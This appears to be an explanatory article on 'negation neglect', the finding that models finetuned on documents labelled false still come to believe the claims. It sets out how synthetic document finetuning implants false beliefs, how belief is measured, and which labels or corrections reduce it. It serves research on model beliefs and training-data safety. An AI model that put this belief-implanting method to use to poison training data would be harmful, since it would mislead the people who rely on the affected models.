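# Negation neglect: why language models and readers can miss a denial placed in a separate sentence

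## What counts as a local or a distant denial, and how a model's belief is tested

Negation neglect is a training failure in large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. After training on documents that contain a claim together with warnings that the claim is false, a model answers questions as if the claim were true. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) named the effect in their LessWrong summary of *Negation Neglect*. It matters because AI companies and safety researchers now write documents to shape what a model treats as true and how it behaves, and some of those documents carry labels. Ordinary training text also contains many labelled falsehoods, from novels to retracted papers. Psychologists study a related question in people, who sometimes keep using information after reading that it was wrong.

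Much depends on where the denial stands. The main example that Mayne and colleagues use is a claim that every model they tested knew to be false beforehand. It can appear in a document in three ways:

- The claim alone: "Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold at the 2024 Olympics."
- The claim with a distant denial: "The following story is false. Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold at the 2024 Olympics."
- The claim with a local denial: "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold at the 2024 Olympics."

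A local denial is a negation inside the sentence that states a claim. A distant denial is a separate sentence or passage stating that a claim is false, when the claim itself is worded as true. The distance is grammatical, so a denial in the next sentence still counts as distant.

A careful reader should draw the same conclusion from both denials, because "It is false that Sheeran won" is true in exactly the circumstances in which "Sheeran did not win" is true. A reader who trusts the writer should conclude from either wording that Sheeran lost or never ran, and a reader who distrusts the writer has equal reason to discount either one. In Bayesian terms, a reader should update on a text according to how much likelier someone was to write it if the claim is false than if it is true, and moving the "not" into another sentence changes that ratio little. A commenter under the post by Mayne and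 colleagues granted that a denial can rationally backfire. A vehement and oddly specific denial that a prime minister had sex in the back room of a furniture shop might make a reader more suspicious, but that suspicion applies equally to both wordings.

The one real difference between a local and a distant denial is scope. "The following story is false" doesn't specify how much of the story is false, since the 2024 Olympics did take place and somebody did win the 100m. A local denial identifies the exact claim being denied. This difference might excuse a reader for keeping some background detail from a story labelled false, but it doesn't justify believing that Sheeran won.

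### Text in the prompt and text in the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the token that actually comes next in the training text becomes more probable. For a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

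$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \, \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $m_t$ is normally 1 for every token. Researchers can set $m_t$ to 0 for chosen tokens, which is called loss masking. The model still reads those tokens as context but is not trained to produce them. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, so when a document opens with a distant denial, the sentence "Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold" contributes to the loss much as it would in an unlabelled document, except that the denial is among the preceding tokens.

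Developers first pretrain a model by applying this procedure to an enormous body of text. They can then finetune it, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller collection, and this also changes the weights. They can also give the model new information in context, by putting it in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats the weights and the context as the only two places where a pretrained model can hold new data.

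When the documents are in context, the prompt contains both the claim and its denial. After finetuning, the prompt contains only the question, so the answer depends on how training on the documents changed the model's weights.

A model may learn different things from the same information depending on whether it reads it in the prompt or is finetuned on it. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on matched data and found that pretrained models generalised more flexibly from the prompt. Finetuned models can fail even at simple reversals, such as inferring "B is the child of A" from "A is the parent of B", although Lampinen and Chaudhry also found cases where finetuning handled reversals well, when the relation was part of a larger structure of knowledge. For distant denials, Mayne and colleagues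 report that models mostly reject the claims when they read the labelled documents in context, but mostly assert them after finetuning on the same documents.

### How researchers implant a claim

The experiments on negation neglect grew out of synthetic document finetuning (SDF), finetuning on many machine-written documents that all imply the same claim. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) described the pipeline, and *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) refined it. In both studies, one of the claims used for finetuning is that cakes should be baked at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F.

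The researchers start from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. They include this detail because a claim alone doesn't specify what else would change. For example, the claim that gravity falls off with the cube of distance leaves unclear whether a year would still last as long. The pipeline then extracts a set of key facts from the description.

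A language model then takes each key fact and proposes kinds of document in which the fact might naturally appear, such as news articles, textbooks or academic papers. It expands each kind into specific ideas, drafts several documents per idea, then critiques and rewrites every draft. Wang and colleagues at first reported that the rewriting substantially increased belief, but they corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the drafting model had not received the universe context, so some drafts were inconsistent with the claim. Once they fixed the bug, the rewriting helped only modestly.

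Slocum and colleagues tested which properties of the documents make a model believe the claim. Consistency with the universe context and plain, direct statements of the claim helped a lot, and realism much less. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference, which is a first hint that models trained this way are little affected by who vouches for a text. The researchers also varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate the documents, while keeping the corpus at 40,000 documents. More variety barely changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model apply the claim far more readily to questions several steps removed from it.

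Slocum and colleagues train models on a mix of 40,000 synthetic documents, each about 500 tokens long, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also start every synthetic document with a marker, DOCTAG, which they mask from the loss. A model trained only on documents about one subject starts to raise that subject unprompted, and both measures counter this. For example, a model trained on a false history of the ALS drug Relyvrio may mention the drug when a user asks for advice about a career in healthcare policy. The marker ties writing about the subject to a cue that normal conversations lack, while the model still trains on every word after the marker.

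Apollo Research (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, dropped the marker, and in some experiments the web text too, because its models had learned the implanted facts but failed to act on them in later tests. Its runs used about 9,600 longer documents, for roughly the same total of 20 million tokens. After training, one model, gpt-oss-120b, trailed off into gibberish in 2 to 10% of responses, and scores on general capability tests fell. An SDF model therefore differs from the original model in more than the implanted belief, so a strange answer may have another cause.

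The training step usually relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ and uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

where $r$, the rank, is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has about 67 million entries. At rank 64 the add-on has about one million. Wang and colleagues used $r = 64$ and $\alpha = 128$ for Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and typically made one pass over 40,000 documents. They also tried changing all the weights, which implanted egregiously false claims more strongly than LoRA did. SDF therefore does not owe its success to some quirk of the small add-on.

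To study denials, Mayne and colleagues generated documents with a similar pipeline. Positive documents present the claim as true. Negated documents are the same texts with several sentences of distant denial added before and after. Slocum and colleagues had already tried shorter disclaimers, which had little effect on the more plausible claims. For local denials, Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents that treat the claim as a myth throughout. The sentences about Sheeran above differ only in where the negation is placed, but the training documents with local and distant denials also differ in the rest of their text.

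### What "belief" means in these tests

Wang and colleagues loosely define belief as behaving consistently with a fact across a wide range of contexts, though they are uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Slocum and colleagues turned this definition into a framework called belief depth, which has three parts that the cake claim illustrates.

Generality is whether the model uses the claim when answering questions that don't mention it. For example, the researchers ask for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. A model that holds the claim should reason that hotter ovens wear out sooner and raise costs. A second language model judges whether the answer fits the implanted claim or the true one. Unrelated beliefs should stay the same, which control questions test. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a 3B model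 (three billion weights) carried implanted claims over to related questions but also shifted on the control questions. An 8B model shifted less on the control questions but did not always carry the claim over.

A model's belief is robust if it survives a challenge. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had the false claim only in their prompt often gave it up, while SDF models mostly kept it, except for some of the most egregious falsehoods. In one transcript, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

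The third part, internal representation, concerns a model's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. A truth probe is a simple classifier that finds a direction in those activations separating true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on general knowledge unrelated to the implanted claims, then applied them to pairs of statements, one giving 350°F and the other 450°F. If the probe labels the 450°F statement true and the 350°F statement false, it has classified the implanted claim as it would real knowledge, which was the result for most SDF claims.

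Mayne and colleagues report a single figure, the belief rate, the share of test answers in which the model treats the claim as true. They ask each finetuned model 50 questions of four types, including open-ended questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, and robustness questions that test whether the model has learned to do more than repeat the claim. The belief rate therefore depends on the mix of questions.

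A model can appear to believe a claim on one test and reject it on another. Slocum and colleagues describe a model that used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but then correctly marked the law as false when asked to criticise a text. An average over both kinds of question would give a middling score, even though neither kind gave a middling result.

Pretence is harder to rule out. As a control, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on open questions and multiple choice, but its score dropped when the prompt also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the same instruction barely changed the scores of SDF models. This is decent evidence against pretence that one prompt starts and another can stop, but weaker evidence against a role that training has written into the weights. In *Difficulties with Evaluating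 a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that apparent SDF beliefs may still be role-play or depend on context, and that checking for a belief after SDF is essentially the same problem as checking for one in a model that hasn't been finetuned. The problem is worse for a chat model because it only produces text. A person's actions can expose an insincere assertion, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement should count as its belief.

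The probes do not show conclusively what a model believes either. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in one model and trained new probes to pick out the false ones. The probes identified all but the most plausible false claims. But the researchers caution that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. For example, their synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and a probe could be detecting that instead of disbelief.

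This reflects a dispute about what belief is. On a representational view, a believer must have some internal structure that expresses the proposition, so probe results are direct evidence about whether a model believes it. Smith and colleagues prefer the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief lets an observer predict what the system will do. Recent evidence suggests that this kind of prediction can work for language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three settings, including screening patients for kidney disease. They used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief about each case as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers. The predictions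 ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

Smolin and Wilder studied uncertain cases, not implanted falsehoods, so their result supports talk of belief in general more than any particular belief rate. By their predictive standard, a model believes Sheeran won if it keeps saying so across question types and when challenged. The standard is less useful for a model that has learned "in the story, Sheeran won" and answers from inside the story whenever his name comes up. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a question the model will answer from outside the story. For a claim about a past race, there may be few such questions other than asking directly whether it really happened.

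## Training experiments with denials in separate sentences

### Short disclaimers

The earliest evidence came from a side experiment by Slocum and colleagues, who wanted to know whether SDF would still work on future models that can tell when someone is trying to change their beliefs. To imitate that situation, they put a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document that revealed the attempt, finetuned on the result, and measured belief as before.

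The researchers wrote two disclaimers. The generic one described the text as a "synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The longer one also summarized the invented world and pointed out which parts of it were false, so it was clear which claims the disclaimer covered.

How well the disclaimers worked depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with. The researchers sort their 24 false claims into four groups. Egregious claims contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that honeybees defending a colony can fly faster than 80 mph. Subtle claims sound technical but turn out to be false when examined, such as the claim that Roman concrete seals its own cracks with methane from the air. The other two groups are false news reports, one about events before the model's training data ends and the other about events after. In one report, the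 golfer Dustin Johnson turns down a $200 million offer in 2022.

Both disclaimers reduced belief in the egregious claims. Neither had much effect on the other three groups, even when the disclaimer spelled out the false parts.

The researchers got the same pattern with a sillier, less discreet warning, which announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". They also trained on both sides of synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant, instead of on documents. A warning at the start of the user's message worked slightly better than one at the start of the assistant's reply, but again only for egregious claims.

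When the researchers asked models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models picked out the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false, so poor reading comprehension doesn't explain the training result. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the models fail to use this ability during training, or use it and absorb the claim anyway.

The disclaimers may not have added much. When the researchers asked the original Llama model to rate how artificial the unlabelled training documents looked, it rated them as highly synthetic for most claims, often nearly as synthetic as documents with a warning. Finetuning on them still implanted the claims. In another test, the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining SDF before using SDF on it, and belief in the implanted claims was no lower.

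A warning may help only with egregious claims because it affects the model only when the model already has grounds for doubt. The number of documents could also explain the pattern. With unlabelled documents, belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. By 10,000, the model held the subtle claims and the older news claims firmly on direct questions, while belief in egregious claims kept growing up to 40,000. If a disclaimer halved what the model learned from each document, 40,000 labelled documents would have the effect of 20,000 unlabelled ones. That would still be plenty to instil the claim about Roman concrete, but perhaps too few for the one about supersonic bees. The observed pattern could therefore arise even if the model gave every disclaimer some weight. The tests show that a short disclaimer fails to prevent belief in plausible claims, but not that models ignore disclaimers.

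One variant did prevent the model from believing the claims, whether or not they were plausible. The researchers again trained on conversations, but opened each with a system prompt (standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message). The prompt labelled the claims as false and then told the model to pretend they were true. The researchers removed it at test time. The same kind of instruction at the top of a document was less effective. It blocked the egregious claims completely and weakened the others on one test, in which the model reads a true and a false account side by side and judges which is more likely. Training text can therefore label a claim as false without making the model believe it, but in this case the text also told the model to pretend the claim was true.

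### The main experiment

Mayne and colleagues asked whether far heavier warnings would work where one-line disclaimers had failed. They made up six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won a gold medal, that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python, and that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. A model's earlier training data contains a good deal of information that counts against the claims about Sheeran and the Queen, but it contains nothing about Holloway and so no particular evidence that he isn't a dentist.

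Each claim has a corpus of about 10,000 documents, according to *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), a later study that reused the data. The documents go well beyond stating that Sheeran won. Some are Reddit threads in which people take his medal for granted and argue about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. A reader who saw such a thread without a label would find no dispute about the medal itself.

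Penman quotes a four-sentence denial from the negated documents. It rejects the achievement, the preparation for it and the incidental details, tells readers not to treat any of it as an account of real events, and calls the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". The denial is emphatic, but it names neither Sheeran nor the Olympics, so a reader has to connect "the described achievement" with the text that follows.

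A third version of the corpus, which Mayne and colleagues call repeated negations, deals with that weakness by putting a reminder that the claim is false immediately before and after every sentence that mentions it. These documents average 1,684 tokens, more than three times the length of those that Slocum and colleagues used, and the denials presumably account for much of the difference.

The researchers finetuned a separate model for each claim, then put that claim's 50 questions to it. Their main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 397 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any given token. Averaged over the six claims, the belief rates were:

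| Condition | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 2.5% |
| After finetuning on positive documents | 92.4% |
| After finetuning on negated documents | 88.6% |
| Negated documents in context, no finetuning | 15.3% |

Positive documents raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points, and negated documents raised it by 86.1. The denials at the start and end of each negated document therefore reduced the effect by only about 4%. Documents with repeated negations produced a similar belief rate to the other two sets. In those documents the warning came in the sentence right after the claim, so the problem has little to do with a model losing track of a warning several hundred tokens back.

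The model could have mostly rejected one of the six claims and still averaged 88.6%. Even then, its belief in that claim must have been at least about 32%, the figure needed if the other five had all reached 100%. Mayne and colleagues report that negation neglect is strongest for the most plausible claims, which fits the direction of the earlier disclaimer tests. But short disclaimers had noticeably reduced belief in egregious claims in those tests, whereas these much longer ones made little difference to a set that includes the Queen's Python textbook. The two studies used different base models and different questions, and Mayne and colleagues had also changed the document pipeline in ways that, in their informal experience, implant beliefs more strongly. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

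The objection about the number of documents applies here too. A belief rate of 92.4% is close to the ceiling, and 10,000 documents may be more than the model needs, so a label could weaken the effect of every document and still leave the final rate almost unchanged. Measuring belief during training can test this. Penman repeated the experiment on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, tested it every five training steps, and found that the labels did little to slow the rise in belief. The same measurements on the larger models would show whether this holds for them too.

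### Why the in-context figure matters

The belief rate of 15.3% comes from the original model, without finetuning, answering questions after reading negated documents in its prompt. This control rules out three other explanations for the 88.6%. The model might be unable to interpret the denials. The denials might be so badly written, or so obviously at odds with the confident text around them, that a sensible reader would disregard them. Or the questions might be leading, and draw out the claim from anyone who had recently heard of it. Each of these would also raise the belief rate when the documents are in the prompt. Since the model mostly rejects the claims in that setting, the denials must be clear enough to act on, and the questions must allow someone who has read the story to deny it.

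The control also gives a realistic target for finetuning on negated documents. Ideally, the belief rate would stay at 2.5%, but it rose to 15.3% even when the model only read the labelled documents in context. This may be because some question types, such as filling in a blank, lead the model to complete a sentence it has just seen. A training method that brought the rate down to about 15% would match the model's performance in context.

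The comparison isn't perfectly matched. Ten thousand documents run to millions of tokens, more than fit in a single prompt, so in context the model can only have read a small part of what it was trained on. With more documents in the prompt, it might have come to believe the claim too. The finetuned model also has to answer from memory, and a person who had read the same page a month earlier might do worse too. But neither difference explains why the finetuned model learned the claim without the denial. Every one of its documents about Sheeran included denials alongside the claim, so if exposure alone mattered, it should have learned both.

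### Other models and other labels

Mayne and colleagues found negation neglect in every model they tested: the large Qwen model, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These models come from three developers and vary widely in size, so a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to be the cause.

There is little evidence that more capable models stop making this mistake. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in models from four families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and found that larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. In the GPT-4.1 series, the results were strongest for the largest model, though they had to train these models on conversations because OpenAI offered no way to train on plain documents. They suggest that bigger models generalise better from a small amount of finetuning data.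 The training documents contained no denials, so the results don't directly show whether size helps a model heed a label. But larger models evidently learn the claim more readily, so their final belief would fall only if size improved their understanding of the label even more.

The effect also occurs with other epistemic qualifiers. Mayne and colleagues replaced the denials with four of these, including a label describing the claim as fictional and one giving it a 3% probability of being true. They placed the qualifiers before and after the document in one setting, and in a second setting also around each sentence that mentioned the claim. Finetuning raised the average belief rate of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 12.0% to above 97% in all settings.

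These results show that the problem extends beyond negation, which has a reputation for giving language models trouble. The models also mishandled "this is a work of fiction" and "this claim has a 3% chance of being true", neither of which contains a negation. A model that was weak only at negation should have handled both. These qualifiers share their position with the distant denials, since both are remarks about a claim that appear outside the sentence making it.

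The 3% label marks the claim as very unlikely rather than false, so a model that had learned this would hedge, perhaps by answering that Sheeran almost certainly didn't win. The finetuned models instead treated the claim as true nearly every time. But because every setting was above 97%, the experiment can't show whether some qualifiers work slightly better than others.

A model can treat a claim it was trained on as fiction even without a label. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers described finetuning Kimi K2.5 on documents about a magnitude 9 earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model would often bring up the earthquake in its reasoning, then dismiss it as something from a film, such as *San Andreas* (2015). This occasionally happened with the team's other claims too, and adding denials never seemed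 to make it much more common. The researcher tentatively suggested that a model needs a known fictional world to assign the claim to. Films already provide one for a disaster in San Francisco, but a bare statement that something is false doesn't. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a successful label might have to provide such a world. The researcher later thought the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, had probably been too low in these runs, so the training may not have instilled the claim.

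### A promising result and its retraction

If labels fail because their form is unfamiliar, a more natural wording might work. Another forum member tested this idea. Writers seldom state that "the document below is false", but they very often attribute a story to a novelist or quote an expert who disputes a claim. The experimenter finetuned a model on documents with each kind of framing, keeping the framings roughly equal in length. The model mostly ignored the outright denial, but naming a well-known fiction author or having a credible expert call the claim false significantly reduced the model's belief in it.

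This looked like an easy remedy, and it fitted the theory that models learn during pretraining which sources to trust. But the experiment used a single claim, and another commenter pointed out that this left two possible explanations. The model might have learned to respect the framing, as the experimenter supposed, or it might have learned from the framing's wording only that this one claim was false. Only the first effect would carry over to a new document about something else.

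After looking again, the experimenter agreed that most of the improvement came from differences in phrasing and from learning to disbelieve the specific claim. Any mention of athletics or medals in the framing seemed to matter a great deal, while blanket denials that didn't name the subject didn't reliably reproduce the benefit.

The retraction is arguably more informative than the original finding. An expert's sentence denying that a singer won an Olympic medal is a distant denial of the story that follows, but depending on its wording, it may also contain a local denial. A model trained on thousands of such sentences can learn that the singer won no medal without connecting them to the story. This would explain why mentioning medals helped and why the expert's authority seemed to matter less than it first did.

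Naming the subject can't be enough by itself, because the longer disclaimer in the tests by Slocum and colleagues also identified the false parts of each document, and it had no effect on plausible claims. Their disclaimer summarised the false world before pointing out what was wrong with it, so it may have repeated the claim in positive form. A fair test of any new framing would train a model on several claims at once, use a label that contains nothing specific to them, and then check whether the label works on a claim without such hints.

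### Repetition, invented claims and finetuning

All of these experiments train a model on a huge amount of text about a single falsehood. Few labelled falsehoods in ordinary training data appear in 10,000 variations that the model reads in one short burst. Slocum and colleagues found that 500 or even 2,000 positive documents generally produced little belief. A hoax that appears on a few dozen web pages, each with a warning, is therefore well outside the range these experiments cover.

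The variety of the training documents also matters for some claims. When the same researchers kept the amount of training fixed but cut the corpus from 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000, repeated many times, the model believed the more plausible claims just as much. But its belief in one egregious claim, that programmers commonly mark code for reviewers to skip, fell from 80% to 50%. Negation neglect for outlandish claims like Sheeran's medal may therefore depend on many distinct supporting documents, which only a deliberate effort would produce. SDF is such an effort, so the result matters to anyone who uses it to train a model on labelled material.

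The documents are also unusually persuasive because the pipeline keeps them consistent with one another. Mayne and colleagues note that real misinformation may be less formal, less consistent with itself and more often in conflict with what a model already knows. Some researchers think models learn during pretraining to use such signs to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. The synthetic documents lack most of these signs, so the model has only the label and the oddity of the claim to go on. This makes the experiments a clean test of labels, but they probably overstate how readily a model would believe a poorly written conspiracy theory with a fact-check attached.

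Training a separate model for each claim gives the model little opportunity to learn what the denial label is for. Every negated document in a run carries a denial, so the model never sees a labelled falsehood next to an unlabelled truth of the same kind. One of the researchers suspects that models haven't seen enough documents in this format to learn how to update on them. The remedy would be to train a model on labelled documents about many claims, along with other documents that plainly describe the same claims as false, so that it might learn the connection. The team tried a small version of this, with mixed to negative results.

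Finally, the experiments all finetune a finished model, but most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Mayne and colleagues used LoRA, with similar results at different ranks up to 64, but training the full set of weights might behave differently. Pretraining also proceeds in smaller steps on far more varied text, where thousands of reports that the American sprinter Noah Lyles won the race would contradict a story about Sheeran's gold medal. Several commenters doubted that negation neglect could survive such conditions, since models would otherwise believe that Harry Potter is real. But a model could learn that he is fictional just from the many documents that discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films, even if it had ignored every label on the stories themselves.

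## Training experiments with denials inside the claim, and with corrections

Finetuned models do mostly learn local denials, which are placed inside the claim itself. Mayne and colleagues tested these on two claims, using their documents that treat the claim as a myth. After finetuning, the belief rate was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other, compared with an average of 88.6% for documents with distant denials.

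A belief rate near zero alone doesn't show that a model learned the denial. The average belief rate was only 2.5% before any finetuning, so a model that ignored the new documents would score about the same as one that learned the denials in them. For a claim that a model already rejects, such as Sheeran's medal, a low score shows only that training on thousands of local denials didn't make the model believe the claim.

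The claim with the 7% rate, that the invented Brennan Holloway works as a dentist, is more informative despite its worse score. In response to open-ended questions about him, the finetuned model denied that he was a dentist. It would have had no basis for denying this without the training, so it must have learned it from the documents. This is evidence from only one claim, but the claim was a demanding test of local denial because it is ordinary, and negation neglect is strongest for plausible claims.

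### Why the model still wrote "dentist"

The remaining errors came from fill-in-the-blank questions. The model sometimes completed a sentence about Holloway with "dentist", although it denied the same claim when it could answer at length. If each of the four question types made up a quarter of the test and all the errors were on fill-in questions, the model got about 28% of those questions wrong.

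Mayne and colleagues interpret this as the "pink elephant" paradox, in which telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. A document stating that Holloway is not a dentist still puts his name next to the word "dentist". After training on thousands of such documents, the model strongly associates the name with the word, and when asked to fill in a single missing word, it may rely on that association without the "not".

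To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment but masked the loss on tokens related to dentistry. The belief rate fell to 1.6%, which is good evidence that training the model to predict those tokens caused the errors.

What the masked model learned about Holloway is less clear. Masking the dentistry words also removes the most important word from each denial, so the model may have learned less about what Holloway is not. A model that had learned nothing about any link between him and dentistry would also score close to zero. The masked model's open-ended answers could settle this. They would contradict the claim if the model had learned the denial, and otherwise would be something like "I don't know who Holloway is."

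The fill-in questions about Holloway are also unusually hard. A model asked who won the 100m can answer "Noah Lyles", but unless the documents gave Holloway another job, the only occupation the model has seen near his name is the wrong one. Telling the model that he is a plumber might fix the errors without any masking.

Models make similar mistakes with text in the prompt. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of cases when the researchers added "not" to a question, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that most of the nine open models they tested were more likely to produce a word shortly after an instruction not to mention it than after a long stretch of other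 text. Neither study finetuned models on denials of a false claim, so neither directly tests the explanation for Holloway.

Association may have contributed to the dentist answers, but it can't explain negation neglect as a whole. Documents with local denials and documents with distant denials both mention the claim frequently. If that were enough to make a model believe the claim, the two sets would have produced similar belief rates.

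### Corrections that name the real winner

Mayne and colleagues also tried strengthening the distant denials by adding corrections, which say what happened instead. For example, a document about Sheeran's medal also explained that Noah Lyles won the race. The stories still presented the claims as true. The average belief rate was 39.9%, so the corrections prevented a little over half of the increase seen in the main experiment.

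Belief remained highest for the more plausible claims. This may be because a correction works best when its affirmative statement matches what the model has already learned. Even a model that learns nothing from "this story is false" can learn "Noah Lyles won the 100m gold", which conflicts with the claim that someone else won. Its earlier training already favours Lyles, so the correction only has to reinforce that. For a plausible claim, earlier training may have included little that supports the correction, and for an invented person it included nothing.

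A correction may also help by naming the subject, which makes it clearer what the denial refers to. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding the sentence about Lyles to the documents and leaving out every statement that the story is false. If belief fell just as far, the competing fact would be causing the drop and the denial would be adding little.

A different kind of experiment suggests that a competing fact can displace a false claim without denying it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Models then trained on geography statements that left out the affected countries preferred the true capital in only 14 of 165 comparisons, while those then trained on the true statements preferred it in 163 of 165. However, these models were trained on the truth after the falsehood,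 whereas Mayne and colleagues put both in the same document.

The same study also gives a reason to interpret low belief rates with caution. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions such as whether the capital is among a given four. In one version of the experiment, models first trained on false statements in place of all the true ones. After correction, these models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but they won the game only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models given the same corrective training without the earlier false training won 88.4% of the time.

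The game landed on the false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds, so the false belief had not survived in some hidden form. The models had instead begun answering yes-or-no questions about the capitals almost at random. When the false statements were added alongside the true ones, which is closer to a document with both a story and its correction, the corrected models still won 82.7% of the time. Even so, a model can answer a direct question correctly without being able to use that answer for anything else.

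Tian and Rizoiu also tested corrections of real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text, with three runs of each, and asked every resulting model 12 questions about the fires. Of the 36 answers for each type of text, 15 contained a claim of arson arrests after training on the false posts, 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text.

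Rewriting the posts largely kept the arson story out of the answers but was less successful at teaching the true figure. After the corrected posts, 18 of the 36 answers gave a wrong number of people charged over deliberately lit fires, about the same as after the false posts (17) and far more than after neutral text (2). A typical answer correctly said that people had been charged over alleged deliberate lighting, but put their number at 14. The runs included only 100 passages about the fires, which may have been too few to teach an exact number.

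### Mixing assertions with local denials

In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers described an experiment that isn't in their paper. They finetuned a model on a mixture in which half the documents were positive and half contained local denials. For the more egregious claims, the final belief rate was near 0%. The researcher quoted this figure from memory, so it deserves less weight than the published results.

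If the recollection is right, the model still rejects the claim after training on the mixture, where half of the documents assert it without any warning. That would rule out the explanation that local denials produce low belief rates simply because the documents containing them no longer word the claim as true.

The result also suggests that the distance between an assertion and its denial matters little. In the mixture, the two are in different documents. In the documents with repeated negations, the denial is in the very next sentence, yet the belief rate was close to that for unlabelled documents. Plainly stating the opposite of a claim in a separate document seems to be more effective than saying right after it that the claim is false.

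One reason for caution is that the mixture may have contained too few positive documents to implant the claim, even without the denials. If the total was about 10,000, as in the main experiment, only 5,000 of them asserted the claim, and in the tests by Slocum and colleagues belief in egregious claims was still growing well beyond that number. A control with 5,000 positive documents and 5,000 on unrelated subjects would show how much of the effect comes from the denials. Another reason is that the recollection covers only egregious claims, where the model's earlier knowledge supports the denials. For a claim like the one about Holloway's job, the model would have no earlier knowledge to favor either side.

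### What else differed between the documents

The newly written documents differ from the negated ones in several ways besides the position of the "not", so position alone may not explain the drop in belief rate from 88.6% to between 0% and 7%.

Most obviously, the negated documents state the claim as true many times. A model that took every sentence about Sheeran at face value, and learned nothing from general remarks about falsity, would believe the claim after training on these documents and reject it after training on documents with the denial inside the claim. This would happen even if the model had no particular difficulty connecting a denial to a distant claim. The way training rewards each token makes this sort of learning plausible.

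The negated documents also differ from documents about the myth of Sheeran's medal in their supporting details. They keep details such as the Reddit threads about Sheeran's training facility, which make sense only if he was a serious athlete. Each such detail is indirect evidence for the medal. Someone writing about the myth would have no reason to present these details as fact, and might also name the real winner, which would add a correction to the denial.

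The denials also differ in how specific they are, because a local denial has to name what it denies, while a distant one can leave it unnamed. The forum experiment with different framings in *gabeorosan's shortform* suggested that this difference may matter a good deal.

Two claims are too few to show how plausibility changes the effect of a local denial. The mixed-document result and the corrections both suggest that a model's earlier knowledge matters, but only the Holloway claim clearly tests a model without that knowledge.

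### A cleaner experiment

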